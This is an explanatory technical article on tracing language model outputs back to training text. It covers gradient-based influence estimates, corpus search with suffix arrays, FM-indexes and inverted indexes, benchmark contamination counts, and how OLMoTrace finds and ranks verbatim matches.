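# Tracing language model outputs to training text by corpus search and lexical retrieval

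## What it means to trace an output to training text

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents called the training corpus. Tracing an output means finding the documents in that corpus that are relevant to a passage the model generated. A publisher might do this because a chatbot's answer reads like a page from one of its books. An engineer might do it because the model keeps giving a wrong date and a document may be the cause. The two broad approaches are to apply calculus to the model's parameters and to search the corpus, much as a search engine searches the web.

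### Tokens, training and text generation

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This loop produces everything from a one-word answer to an essay. Wollowski (2024) calls it text completion in *Large Language Models*.

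Training uses the same predictions. At each position in the corpus, the training software computes the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that comes next. It then slightly adjusts the parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model, to lower the loss. Tracing takes work because the finished parameters don't record which document contributed what.

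Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses the most text, from a broad mix of sources. Midtraining comes next. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and applies it to any intermediate phase, typically one with more code, mathematics and instructions than pretraining had. Post-training comes last and turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks whose answers a program can check. "Training corpus" covers the text of all these stages.

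In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) count 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining text, 34 billion of midtraining text and 1.6 billion of post-training text for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Post-training text is only about 0.03 percent of the total, but leaving it out of a search is a mistake. When an OLMo model solved a combinatorics competition problem, Liu and colleagues found one line of its calculation verbatim in the post-training data.

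An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. If every word is one token, the sentence "The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair" has ten tokens. It contains nine 2-grams, eight 3-grams and so on up to a single 10-gram, for a total of 55 runs including the single words. Finding the 10-gram in a corpus is more interesting than finding a 2-gram such as "for the", which appears in any corpus of English.

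### Presence, support and influence

The Space Needle sentence comes, nearly unchanged, from a case study by Liu and colleagues. An OLMo model generated it, and they used their search tool to find the same words in the training data. How much that match shows depends on the question, and people who trace outputs ask at least three. Here, presence means whether the corpus contains the words, support means whether a document states the fact, and influence means whether the model would answer differently if its developers had trained it without that document.

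A toy corpus of five documents shows how they come apart:

- A: "The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair."
- B: "Seattle put up the Space Needle for the world's fair it held in 1962."
- C: "True or false? The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair."
- D: "The Eiffel Tower was built for the 1889 World's Fair."
- E: "Ferries cross Puget Sound all day."

Documents A and C contain the exact words, but only A and B support the claim, since C contains only a question. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) turns both questions into formal tests. The exact-match test gives 1 if a chosen span of the output occurs word for word in the source, and 0 otherwise. The entailment test gives 1 if the span, read in its context, logically follows from the source. The results depend on which span is chosen.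 If the model had added that the Space Needle stands in Portland, document A would still support the first half of the sentence, but no document should support the second.

Neither test involves the model. The same documents would pass if a different model, or a person, had produced the same sentence, as Worledge and colleagues point out for support. The supporting source does not have to be in the training corpus, and could be a guidebook printed after the model was trained.

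Influence can't be determined by reading the five documents, because it depends on how the existing model differs from the one that the same training would have produced without a given document. Worledge and colleagues describe two ways to compare these models, by how much the loss on the output changes or by whether the output itself changes. If removing document A from training lowers the probability of "1962" from 0.9 to 0.8, the loss changes, but a model that always picks the most likely token still generates "1962". If the model trained without document A instead answers "Seattle built it for the 1962 fair", the wording changes but the claim does not, so the second comparison also requires deciding what counts as a different output.

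A document can support an output without measurably influencing it, or influence it without supporting it. If ten thousand documents state when and why Seattle built the Space Needle, removing any one of them from the training data will probably have no measurable effect on the output, though removing all ten thousand might. A document that doesn't mention Seattle, however, could make "World's Fair" a likelier ending for any sentence about a tower. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) reports many documents of this second kind among those that its gradient-based method, TrackStar, ranks as influential.

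The literature uses "attribution" in two senses. Chang and colleagues use it for finding documents that entail a fact, and use "influence" for effects on the model. Elsewhere, "training-data attribution" usually means estimating influence. Readers told that a method "attributes" an output to a document therefore have to check which sense is meant. It is clearer to call a document "supporting" if it states or entails the output, and "influential" if removing it from the training data or adding it would change the output.

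### Estimating influence from gradients

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to delete it from the training data, train the model again and compare the results. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, repeating that training would cost $2.75 million and measure the influence of only one document or one group of documents.

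Gradient-based attribution estimates the outcome of that experiment from the model that already exists. At its core is the influence function, which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write in this form:

$$I(d,q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

Here q is the query (a prompt and the output being traced), d is a training document, and L is the loss. The query gradient ∇L(q) lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss on the output changes as that parameter changes. The training gradient ∇L(d) is the same kind of list for the document. H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the training loss, which describe how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the directions in which the loss curves steeply, where a document can shift the parameters only a little,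 and enlarges the flat ones. The ⊤ turns the first list from a column into a row, so the whole product is a single number. A large positive number means that giving d slightly more weight in training would lower the loss on the output, making the output more probable. (Chang and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so their number estimates the change in loss itself.) For a model with 8 billion parameters, H has 64 quintillion entries, so methods for large models replace it with an approximation.

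### Searching the text instead

A search starts from the output's text and looks for documents that resemble it. It may look for identical runs of tokens, rank documents by the words they share with the output (BM25 is the standard formula), or rank them by embedding similarity, the closeness of two texts' vector representations. All of these methods need the corpus, so outsiders can't use them when a developer keeps its training data private. They may not need the model under study, though an embedding search needs some model to compute the vectors. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) use the term "data-similarity" only for methods that build their features from the text alone.

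A search can establish whether a passage is in the training text, and someone who reads the results can establish whether they support the output. Inferring that they influenced the output is conjecture. Liu and colleagues describe the idea that documents with overlapping words are likely to be influential as a heuristic, and they warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it.

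People accept this limitation largely because gradient-based methods take so much computation and storage. To make TrackStar reusable, Chang and colleagues computed a gradient for each of the 365 million passages of C4, a corpus of web text with 160 billion tokens, and compressed it to 65,536 numbers. The resulting index takes up 87 terabytes. An average passage has about 440 tokens, perhaps two kilobytes of text, so the index is more than a hundred times the size of the corpus. OLMoTrace, a search tool by Liu and colleagues, covers 4.6 trillion tokens, nearly thirty times as many, and keeps its index on 40 terabytes of solid-state disk. At TrackStar's rate per token, a gradient index for the same corpus would need about 2,500 terabytes. OLMoTrace runs on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. Over 98 test conversations, it took an average of 4.46 seconds to find the matches for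 an answer of about 458 tokens and fetch the surrounding text.

| | TrackStar on C4 | OLMoTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens covered | 160 billion | 4.6 trillion |
| Documents or passages | 365 million | 3.2 billion |
| Storage | 87 TB (index) | 40 TB (disks holding the index) |
| What it estimates or finds | influence | verbatim matches |

The last row shows that the two systems address different questions, so the table does not rank them. The system that needs more resources addresses the harder question.

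The gap is also narrowing. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, cut gradient storage by up to a factor of 20 compared with an earlier method, but leave tests at full pretraining scale to future work. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, compress each gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model from 62 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes, using a quarter of a second of GPU time per example. At those rates, processing the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo-2-32B-Instruct would take roughly 25 years of GPU time, or nine days on a thousand GPUs, and some 370 terabytes of storage. This is a rough extrapolation, since Heo and colleagues measured fine-tuning examples and pretraining documents may be longer. Still, Liu and colleagues (2025) called influence functions on trillions of tokens "intractable", and that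 now looks too strong. It would be more accurate to say that they take about as much computation as training the model again, though one pass would serve any number of later queries.

### Scoring a ranked list

BM25, embedding search and gradient methods all rank documents, and researchers compare these methods by how high they rank the correct ones. Fact tracing is the task of finding the training examples from which a model learned a fact, and in this task a document normally counts as correct if it supports the fact.

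Suppose we search the same five documents with two queries. For the Space Needle sentence, the correct documents are A and B, and the search returns C, A, D, B, E in that order. For "The Eiffel Tower was built for the 1889 World's Fair", the only correct document is D, and the search ranks it first.

Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, depends only on the rank of the first correct document for each query. That document is A in the Space Needle list, at rank 2, which scores 1/2, and D in the Eiffel Tower list, at rank 1, which scores 1. The MRR is the average of the two scores, 0.75, and would stay the same if document B dropped to last place.

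Papers define recall@k, which is computed from the top k results, in two ways. Chang and colleagues use the share of queries with at least one correct document in the top k. In the example, this gives a recall@1 of 0.5, because only the Eiffel Tower query has a correct document ranked first, and a recall@2 of 1.0. The other definition takes the share of each query's correct documents that appear in the top k, then averages over queries. This gives a recall@2 of 0.75, because the top two results for the Space Needle query include A but not B. Yu and colleagues use a version of this definition in which k equals the number of correct documents for the query, which also gives 0.75. Because the same ranking can score differently under the two definitions, a recall figure quoted without its definition is nearly useless for comparing papers.

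MRR and recall don't measure influence when the documents counted as correct are those that support the fact. A method could score zero on both and still have found every document that influenced the model. The labels also contain errors. Nobody has marked by hand which of C4's 365 million passages state which facts, so Chang and colleagues had a second language model judge whether a retrieved passage entails the fact. They checked 100 passages it had accepted and 100 it had rejected, and found error rates of 13 and 11 percent, respectively.

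## Choosing a corpus and building an index that can search it

Most commercial developers don't publish their training text, but a few research groups do. Outsiders can search the full training text only for these groups' models, which researchers call fully open.

### Models with open training text

The best-known family comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues published the text of every stage: up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for midtraining, 50 or 100 billion for an extra stage that teaches the model to handle long documents, and the post-training data. According to Ai2, Olmo Hybrid, a later 7-billion-parameter model, reuses the pretraining mix of the larger Olmo 3, so one pretraining index would serve both. The newest release, announced in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* on November 30, 2026, consists of five small models, with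 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and their training data. Ai2 presents them as a modern counterpart to Pythia, a 2023 suite that the research group EleutherAI trained on a public collection called the Pile. Ettinger and colleagues also count Marin (Stanford), Apertus (Swiss AI) and K2-V2 (LLM360) as fully open.

Having the files is not the same as being able to search them. Two related projects run free public indexes. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe the engine on which OLMoTrace runs, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, describe a compressed version for larger corpora. The lists of corpora in infini-gram's *API Endpoint* and infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* cover only some of the open models:

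| Models | Training text | Public index |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | the Pile, 383 billion tokens | both projects, complete |
| OLMo 2 Instruct (13B and 32B), OLMoE Instruct | 4.6 trillion tokens | infini-gram, all stages |
| Olmo 3 | about 6 trillion tokens | none on either list, but OLMoTrace works with it in Ai2's online demo |
| Olmicro | 0.6 to 5.3 trillion tokens | none on either list |
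| Marin, Apertus, K2-V2 | open | none on either list |

EleutherAI trained a second set of Pythia models on a copy of the Pile without its duplicates, and counts from the public index don't apply to those models. One OLMo 2 index covers only the pretraining text and is easy to pick by mistake. It leaves out the last 35 billion tokens of training text, including all the post-training text.

Anyone who downloads open data to build an index may also have to choose between a data pool, which is the cleaned text the developers collected, and a data mix, which is the text they trained on. Ettinger and colleagues released both for Olmo 3. The pretraining pool has about 9 trillion tokens and the mix about 6 trillion. The team left some documents in the pool out of training and used others several times because it judged them to be of high quality. Claims about what a model was trained on should therefore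 rest on the mix for that model. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page links the 32-billion-parameter model to a mix of 5.5 trillion tokens, while the mix for the smaller model has 5.9 trillion.

### Standing in for closed models

For a closed model, the usual substitute for the training corpus is Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of public web pages. Xu and colleagues note that developers train language models mainly on text sampled from archives like this one. A match in Common Crawl shows that a passage was on the public web when the crawler visited, but not whether the developer trained on the page or filtered it out. The seven crawls on infini-gram mini's list run from January to July 2025, so a page in them may be newer than the model and may even contain text that the model wrote.

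Coverage is also thin. Those seven crawls hold 65 terabytes of text, while Xu and colleagues estimate the whole archive at about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes). The archive doesn't include licensed books or private post-training conversations.

Sometimes a closer substitute exists. Meta never published Llama 2's training corpus, but it described the sources behind the first LLaMA, and the RedPajama corpus (1.4 trillion tokens, also on infini-gram's list) follows that description. Common Crawl keeps a separate news archive. *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world*, from the University of Graz, puts the archive's size at more than 100 terabytes of HTML from 2016 to 2026, in about 30,000 files.

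Searching a substitute for the model's training corpus probably produces fewer matches. Liu and colleagues used an index of the Pile to predict each next token in text that several models had generated. The predictions matched the text from GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which were trained on the Pile, more often than the text from Llama 2. The researchers think the shared training data is the likely reason, though the models also differ in size and tokenizer.

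### Suffix arrays

Without an index, a program has to read the whole corpus for every query. DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus that makes up about 95 percent of OLMo 2's pretraining text, is 16.7 terabytes, so reading it from a disk at one gigabyte per second takes more than four and a half hours. Building an index lets the program do most of the work once, before any queries.

Infini-gram's index is a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some token to the end, so a text of eight tokens has eight suffixes. Take the phrase "the fair and the needle and the ferry", count each word as one token, and number the words from 1 to 8. Sorting the suffixes alphabetically gives this list:

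| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the ferry |
| 2 | 3 | and the needle and the ferry |
| 3 | 2 | fair and the needle and the ferry |
| 4 | 8 | ferry |
| 5 | 5 | needle and the ferry |
| 6 | 1 | the fair and the needle and the ferry |
| 7 | 7 | the ferry |
| 8 | 4 | the needle and the ferry |

The suffix array is the middle column: 6, 3, 2, 8, 5, 1, 7, 4. The suffixes take no extra space because the program can read each one from the original text, starting at the given word.

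Sorting puts all the suffixes that begin with the same phrase next to each other, so a program can count a phrase by finding the first and last rows of its block. To count "and the", the program starts in the middle, at row 5. That row begins with "needle", which comes after "and" in the alphabet, so the block must be higher up. Row 3, "fair", also comes too late. Row 2 begins with "and the", so the block ends there. Row 1 does too, so the block starts there. The phrase occurs twice, and the two rows give its positions, words 6 and 3, without further searching.

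This procedure is called binary search. Each step halves the remaining rows, so doubling the corpus adds one step. A trillion rows take about 40 steps. At each step the program reads an entry of the array and then the text at that position, so a query takes about 80 disk reads.

Infini-gram stores each token as a two-byte number and each entry of the array as a five-byte pointer, or seven bytes per token in total. RedPajama's index therefore takes up about 10 terabytes. A table counting every five-token sequence in the same corpus would need 28 terabytes and couldn't answer a six-token query. Liu and colleagues built the RedPajama index in about two days on one machine with 128 processors and a tebibyte of memory.

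Queries need far less hardware, because the index stays on disk. In Liu and colleagues' tests on RedPajama, counting how often a run of tokens occurs took 18 to 20 milliseconds on average, whether the run had two tokens or a thousand. Length hardly matters because each disk read fetches a whole block of about 4,000 bytes, and comparing text in memory is much faster than reading it from disk. The program also requests index entries it may need a few steps later, which makes it about five times faster.

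To show a match in context, infini-gram looks up the pointer in a second, much smaller file that records where each document starts. A separator between documents prevents a match from running across two of them. The engine can also combine phrases with AND and OR, but by default the public service counts two phrases as occurring together only if at most 100 tokens separate them. If a phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the service examines a random sample and estimates the count. According to the infini-gram documentation, even an ordinary query like "birds AND oil" can return zero because of this sampling. Each reply has a field that marks estimated counts, and an estimated zero is not evidence that the corpus has no matches.

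These figures also let us estimate the storage and build time for a do-it-yourself index. The smallest Olmicro model trained on about 620 billion tokens. If its tokenizer is small enough for two-byte token IDs, an index at seven bytes per token would occupy 4.4 terabytes, and at the RedPajama rate it would take less than a day to build. Ai2 says pretraining this model takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs. Someone who finds a suspicious document could therefore retrain the model without it, which is impractical for most models with publicly searchable training data.

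### Compressing the index

A petabyte of web text would need a suffix array larger than the text. Infini-gram mini uses an FM-index, which biologists have long used to search genomes. It stores neither the text in its original order nor the full suffix array. What it keeps is the character that comes before each suffix, in sorted order. The usual example is the word "banana", with a dollar sign to mark the end:

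| Row | Character before | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | $ |
| 2 | n | a$ |
| 3 | n | ana$ |
| 4 | b | anana$ |
| 5 | $ | banana$ |
| 6 | a | na$ |
| 7 | a | nana$ |

The middle column, "annb$aa", is called the Burrows–Wheeler transform. It has the same letters as the original, and the original can be rebuilt from it because the copies of each letter appear in the same order in the middle column as they do at the start of the suffixes. For example, the first n in the middle column is the same n in "banana" as the first n that begins a suffix, and the second n matches the second.

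A search for "ana" uses this regularity and works backward from the last letter. Rows 2 to 4 begin with "a". The characters before them are n, n and b, so two of the three can extend to "na". Those two are the first and second n in the middle column, so they lead to the first and second suffixes that begin with n, in rows 6 and 7. The character before each of those rows is an a. These are the second and third a in the column, so they lead to the second and third suffixes that begin with a, in rows 3 and 4. Both rows begin with "ana", so it occurs twice.

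The index saves space in two ways. First, it gives common characters short codes, so a character of ordinary text takes about 2.1 bits instead of 8, and the coded text is 26 percent of the original size. Second, it stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and every 64th entry of a reverse table used to rebuild passages. To find a missing entry, the program steps backward through the text until it reaches a stored one. Adding these sampled entries brings the index to 44 percent of the size of the text.

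The FM-index takes up about a quarter as much space as infini-gram's index. For DCLM-baseline, the FM-index takes up 7.5 terabytes, while infini-gram's index, at seven bytes for each of the 4.34 trillion tokens, comes to 30 terabytes, not quite twice the size of the text. Xu and colleagues say their index takes up 7 percent as much space as a suffix array, but they are comparing it with one six times the size of the text. That suffix array has a five-byte pointer for every byte of text, whereas infini-gram has one for every token.

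This index is slower to use. Counting a query's matches takes at least one step per character in the query, so a ten-character query takes up to 0.4 seconds and a thousand-character query on DCLM-baseline takes 25 seconds. The text is no longer stored in order on the disk, so the program has to rebuild a passage one character at a time, which takes up to 4.5 seconds for 3,000 characters. Searching for two phrases near each other is impractical because the program would have to compute the position of every match for both phrases.

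Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text this way: the Pile, DCLM-baseline and three monthly crawls. That took the equivalent of 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days, or 19 hours on 1,500 machines. The public list of indexed text has since grown to about 83 terabytes.

### Benchmark questions in web text

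The first large use of the index was to search for questions from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. If a test question is in the training corpus, a model may answer it from memory. Xu and colleagues took up to 1,000 questions from each of 24 benchmarks and cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces, starting a new piece at every word. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80 percent of its pieces occurred in the corpus.

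In DCLM-baseline, 27.7 percent of the questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, were dirty. About a third of the questions from ARC, a set of school science questions, were too. The paper's summary and detailed tables disagree by a percentage point or two in places, so the decimals are unreliable. Newer and harder tests were cleaner, and Humanity's Last Exam had no dirty questions in any corpus. But 3 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, appeared in the January 2025 crawl after being absent from the older corpora.

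A dirty question can appear in the corpus without its answer, so Xu and colleagues used a language model to check one matching passage for each. The model classified 82.6 percent of the dirty entries in DCLM-baseline as appearing with the exact answer, 10.9 percent as having no answer, and 1 percent as false alarms, mostly very short questions that also occur in ordinary conversation.

The highest figure, 40.1 percent for the reading test SQuAD, is weaker evidence than it looks. For reading tests, the search covered the passage the model has to read but not the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia and its answers are phrases in those passages, so any corpus that includes the Wikipedia article will contain both, even if nobody has posted the questions online. The MMLU result doesn't have this problem.

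SQuAD's rate also depended on the crawl, at 2.7 percent in January 2025's and 33 percent in February's. Anyone who uses Common Crawl as a substitute for a closed model's data should therefore search several monthly crawls.

### Inverted indexes and automata

Suffix arrays and FM-indexes treat text as one long string. An inverted index, which most search engines use, lists the documents that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. For the five toy documents about the Space Needle, the entry for "needle" is A, B, C, the entry for "1889" is D, and the entry for "fair" is A, B, C, D. To find documents with both "needle" and "fair", the program takes the documents that appear in both entries. If the index also records how often each word occurs in each document, the program can rank the results, which makes an inverted index the natural choice for BM25.

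Phrases are harder to search for than single words because the index has to store the position of every word. To find "space needle", the program checks whether "needle" comes right after "space". This works well for rare words, but in a phrase made of common words, such as "it was at the", each word's list of positions may have billions of entries.

*What's In My Big Data?*, by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, indexes 35 terabytes of training text with the search engine Elasticsearch. The index takes up about twice as much space as the text. Xu and colleagues know of no larger use of an inverted index on such text.

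Rusty-DAWG, by William Merrill, Noah Smith and Elazar, uses an automaton, a network of states joined by arrows, each labeled with a token. The paths from the start state spell exactly the runs of tokens that occur in the corpus. The program reads a model's output one token at a time and follows the arrows. When no arrow fits, it drops tokens from the front of its current match until one does.

Suppose the corpus is again "the fair and the needle and the ferry", and a model generates "and the fair". The program follows the arrows for "and" and then "the", matching two tokens. No arrow for "fair" follows, because "and the fair" isn't in the corpus. The program drops "and" and finds that "the fair" does occur, so the match is again two tokens long. One pass over the output gives the length of the longest match ending at every token, however large the corpus is. This is useful for studying how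 much of a model's text is new. However, this kind of index needs by far the most storage, 29 times the size of the text according to Xu and colleagues, who report that the largest corpus indexed this way was 1.3 terabytes.

### Choices that change a count

Different tools can return different counts for the same phrase in the same corpus, and the simplest reason is that they treat case differently. Three of the toy documents contain "World's Fair", while document B has "world's fair". A search for "World's Fair" would return a count of three in infini-gram and infini-gram mini, which are case-sensitive. Elasticsearch lowercases text by default, so it would find four documents. In infini-gram, an OR query can cover both spellings.

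The tokenizer matters because infini-gram converts the query to tokens and searches for those tokens. A search for "a" counts the word "a", not the letter. Infini-gram mini searches characters instead, so its count for "fair" includes "fairly" and "affair". The tokenizer also changes the apparent length of a match. The same sample of Ai2's Dolma corpus has 9.2 billion tokens with Llama 2's tokenizer and 8.0 billion with OLMo's, so a ten-token match is a slightly longer piece of text with OLMo's. The public indexes of OLMo 2 use the Llama 2 tokenizer, so their token counts differ from counts made with the model's own tokenizer.

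Differences in whitespace can make an exact search miss phrases in text from PDFs and code. If a line break separates "World's" from "Fair", an exact search for the phrase with a space won't find it. A search of an inverted index of words usually will, because the index ignores whitespace between words. Curly and straight apostrophes can also split a phrase's count between two versions.

Duplicates can change a count more than all of these. Xu and colleagues, citing Elazar's work, note that more than 60 percent of the documents in the Pile are duplicates, so a phrase with 500 matches there may come from a few pages. Reporting the number of distinct documents next to the number of occurrences helps, as does checking whether the developer removed duplicates or, as with Olmo 3, deliberately repeated some text.

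Sharding, which means splitting a corpus into parts with an index for each, should not change an exact count, because the program adds up the counts from all the parts. Subtracting the count in the pretraining index from the count in the full OLMo 2 index gives the number of times a phrase occurs in the later stages. Adding counts from different corpora is only valid if the corpora don't overlap. RedPajama already includes C4, the web corpus that Chang and colleagues used for TrackStar, so adding their counts includes every C4 match twice. Liu and colleagues' total of 5 trillion tokens has this double counting. Sharding can also change ranked results. By default, Elasticsearch calculates how rare a word is separately in each shard, so the same document can get a different score depending on which shard it is in.

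Public indexes also disappear. In June 2024, infini-gram's *CHANGELOG* announced an index of Dolma version 1.7 and gave users nine days' notice that support for version 1.6 would end. Anyone who publishes a count should record the index name, the date, and the exact query, including its token IDs.

A suffix array is usually the best choice for finding an exact phrase in a corpus of a few trillion tokens. An FM-index makes sense when disk space is the main constraint, and an inverted index makes sense when the wording may differ or the results need ranking.

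| | Suffix array (infini-gram) | FM-index (infini-gram mini) | Inverted index (*What's In My Big Data?*) | Automaton (Rusty-DAWG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a phrase | yes, about 20 ms | yes, 0.4 s for 10 characters, up to 25 s for 1,000 | yes, slow for common words | yes, if it stores counts |
| Locate and show matches | yes, in milliseconds | yes, 2 to 4.5 s | yes | only if it stores positions |
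| Find phrases that occur together | yes, estimated for common phrases | impractical | yes | no |
| Rank documents | no | no | yes | no |
| Index size relative to text | about 2 times | 0.44 times | about 2 times | 29 times |

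## Finding verbatim matches in a model's output

An index can count any phrase in milliseconds, but someone with a 450-token answer doesn't know which phrases to look up. OLMoTrace chooses them automatically and shows training documents that contain them. Liu and colleagues divide the process into five steps: find the passages of the answer that occur word for word in the training corpus, keep the most distinctive ones, fetch documents that contain them, merge duplicates and rank what is left. The first step takes most of the computation.

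### One lookup for each position

The program splits the answer into tokens with the Llama 2 tokenizer, which the index also uses. It then looks for maximal matching spans, which are runs of tokens that occur in the corpus and aren't part of a longer run that also occurs there. To keep the results readable, a span can't begin or end mid-word or continue past a period or line break. A paragraph copied from a book will therefore show up as several matches, each no longer than a sentence.

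No two maximal spans start at the same token, because the shorter one would be part of the longer one. The program therefore only needs the longest match from each starting position. It takes the suffix that runs from that position to the end of the answer and looks it up in the suffix array, the alphabetical list of all the suffixes in the corpus. The corpus almost never contains the whole suffix, but the lookup still finds where it would go in the list.

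The longest match must be in the entry just above the gap or the one just below it, because alphabetical order puts all the entries that begin with the same words in one block. If an entry far down the list shared its first four words with the suffix, every entry between it and the gap would share them too, including the one just below the gap. So the program compares the suffix with these two entries and takes the longer match.

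The eight-word corpus "the fair and the needle and the ferry" shows how this works. Suppose a model generates "the needle and the fair":

| Suffix of the answer | Entry above the gap | Entry below the gap | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| the needle and the fair | the ferry | the needle and the ferry | the needle and the |
| needle and the fair | ferry | needle and the ferry | needle and the |
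| and the fair | (top of the list) | and the ferry | and the |
| the fair | needle and the ferry | the fair and the needle… | the fair |
| fair | and the needle and the ferry | fair and the needle… | fair |

Some of these matches lie inside others. To remove them, the program goes through the list from the start of the answer and keeps a match only if it ends later than the previous one. That leaves "the needle and the" and "the fair".

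The real index has 12 parts, so the program searches all of them and takes the longest match. It then runs another lookup to find every place where that match occurs. This adds little time because most of the data it needs is already in memory.

### How much time this saves

The obvious alternative is to look up every possible span, and a 450-token answer has about 101,000. Each lookup takes about 80 disk reads in each of the 12 parts, for a total of 97 million reads. The reads take 20 minutes at 80,000 per second, the limit for OLMoTrace's disks.

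DJ Search, an algorithm Liu had used in earlier research on how much of a text is new, needs far fewer lookups. If a span of tokens doesn't occur in the corpus, neither does any longer span that contains it. The algorithm therefore adds tokens to the end of the current span as long as the span still occurs in the corpus, and drops a token from the front whenever it doesn't. Every lookup moves either the start or the end of the span forward, and neither can move more than 450 times, so 900 lookups are enough. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before, so they have to run one after another, which takes 18 seconds at 20 milliseconds each.

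OLMoTrace needs 450 lookups, and none depends on another, so they can all run at once.

| Method | Lookups for 450 tokens | Run at the same time? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every span | about 101,000 | yes | 20 minutes (estimate) |
| DJ Search | up to 900 | no | 18 seconds (estimate) |
| OLMoTrace | 450 | yes | 4.5 seconds (measured) |

With so many lookups running at once, the number of reads the disks can handle limits the speed. Liu and colleagues therefore turned off infini-gram's prefetching of index entries, because some prefetched entries were never used and reading them slowed the other lookups.

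### Choosing the distinctive matches

In a corpus of trillions of tokens, even ordinary phrases of at least ten tokens often have a match. Highlighting every match would cover most of an answer, so OLMoTrace keeps only one span for every 20 tokens of the answer, rounded up. A 450-token answer gets 23 spans.

It picks the spans with the lowest span unigram probability. A token's unigram probability is its share of all the tokens in the corpus, and a span's is the product of these shares:

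$$P(\text{span}) = p(t_1)\times p(t_2)\times\cdots\times p(t_n)$$

Here are two spans with made-up but realistic shares, counting each word as one token:

| Span | Share of each token | Product |
|---|---|---|
| it was one of the most | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| ferries cross Puget Sound | 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻²⁰ |

The span about ferries ranks higher despite being two words shorter, because its product is millions of times smaller. Length also affects the ranking, since every extra token multiplies the product by a number below one. A span made of words as common as those in "it was one of the most" would need to be about ten words long to rank as high as the four-word span about ferries.

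The formula wrongly treats tokens as independent. A legal disclaimer made of fairly unusual words gets a very low probability even if the same disclaimer is on a million web pages. Counting pairs or triples of tokens would catch some of these cases, but Liu and colleagues chose single tokens because a table of pairs or triples is much harder to prepare in advance. A highlight therefore indicates unusual words, but the phrase itself may be common, and a user has to count it in the index to find out.

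The 5 percent quota also limits checks for copied text. An unhighlighted passage may still be in the corpus, because 23 other spans may have ranked higher.

### Fetching, merging and ranking the documents

OLMoTrace fetches up to ten passages from the corpus for each span it keeps. Most maximal spans occur no more than ten times. If a span occurs more often, the program picks ten at random, so the list can leave out the original source of a much-copied sentence. Each passage comes with 80 tokens of text, which the user can expand to 500. Most pretraining documents also have a link to the web page they came from.

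The program then combines passages from the same document and joins overlapping spans into one highlight. Liu (2025) warns in *Going beyond open data* that a highlighted passage may not occur in one piece in any document. In the toy example, "the needle and the" and "the fair" share a word, so if the program kept both, it would highlight "the needle and the fair", which isn't in the corpus. Anyone reporting the length of a match should measure it in the document rather than from the highlight.

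Finally, the program ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the whole answer as the query. The score also sets the highlight color, which is strongest for spans whose top-ranked document has a high score.

This ranking is needed because a verbatim match can come from a text about an unrelated subject. If a model writes that the singer Celine Dion "has been involved in philanthropy", those five words may also appear in a corpus article about another person. A user who saw that article at the top of the list might take it for the source of the claim. Ranking by the whole answer puts the article below documents that mention Dion and her music. The developers found that BM25 ranked documents about as well as neural embedding models, and it doesn't need a GPU.

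BM25 can only reorder the documents that OLMoTrace has already fetched. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, describes asking Olmo 3 for a conference biography of himself. The model wrongly described him as a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and an employee of Anthropic. One of the matches OLMoTrace displayed was "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", from a text about a man named Matt Hall. None of the documents Willison saw had anything to do with Willison himself. The corpus may well contain pages about him, but a page that shares no long phrase with the answer is never fetched, so BM25 can't rank it.

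OLMoTrace works better when the model repeats a stock sentence. OLMo 2 13B Instruct told users that its knowledge ended in August 2023, although its pretraining text ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found post-training examples that gave the August date. Liu says these examples probably explain the model's answer, but reports no experiment testing this. Ai2 later removed statements about knowledge cutoffs from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter model.

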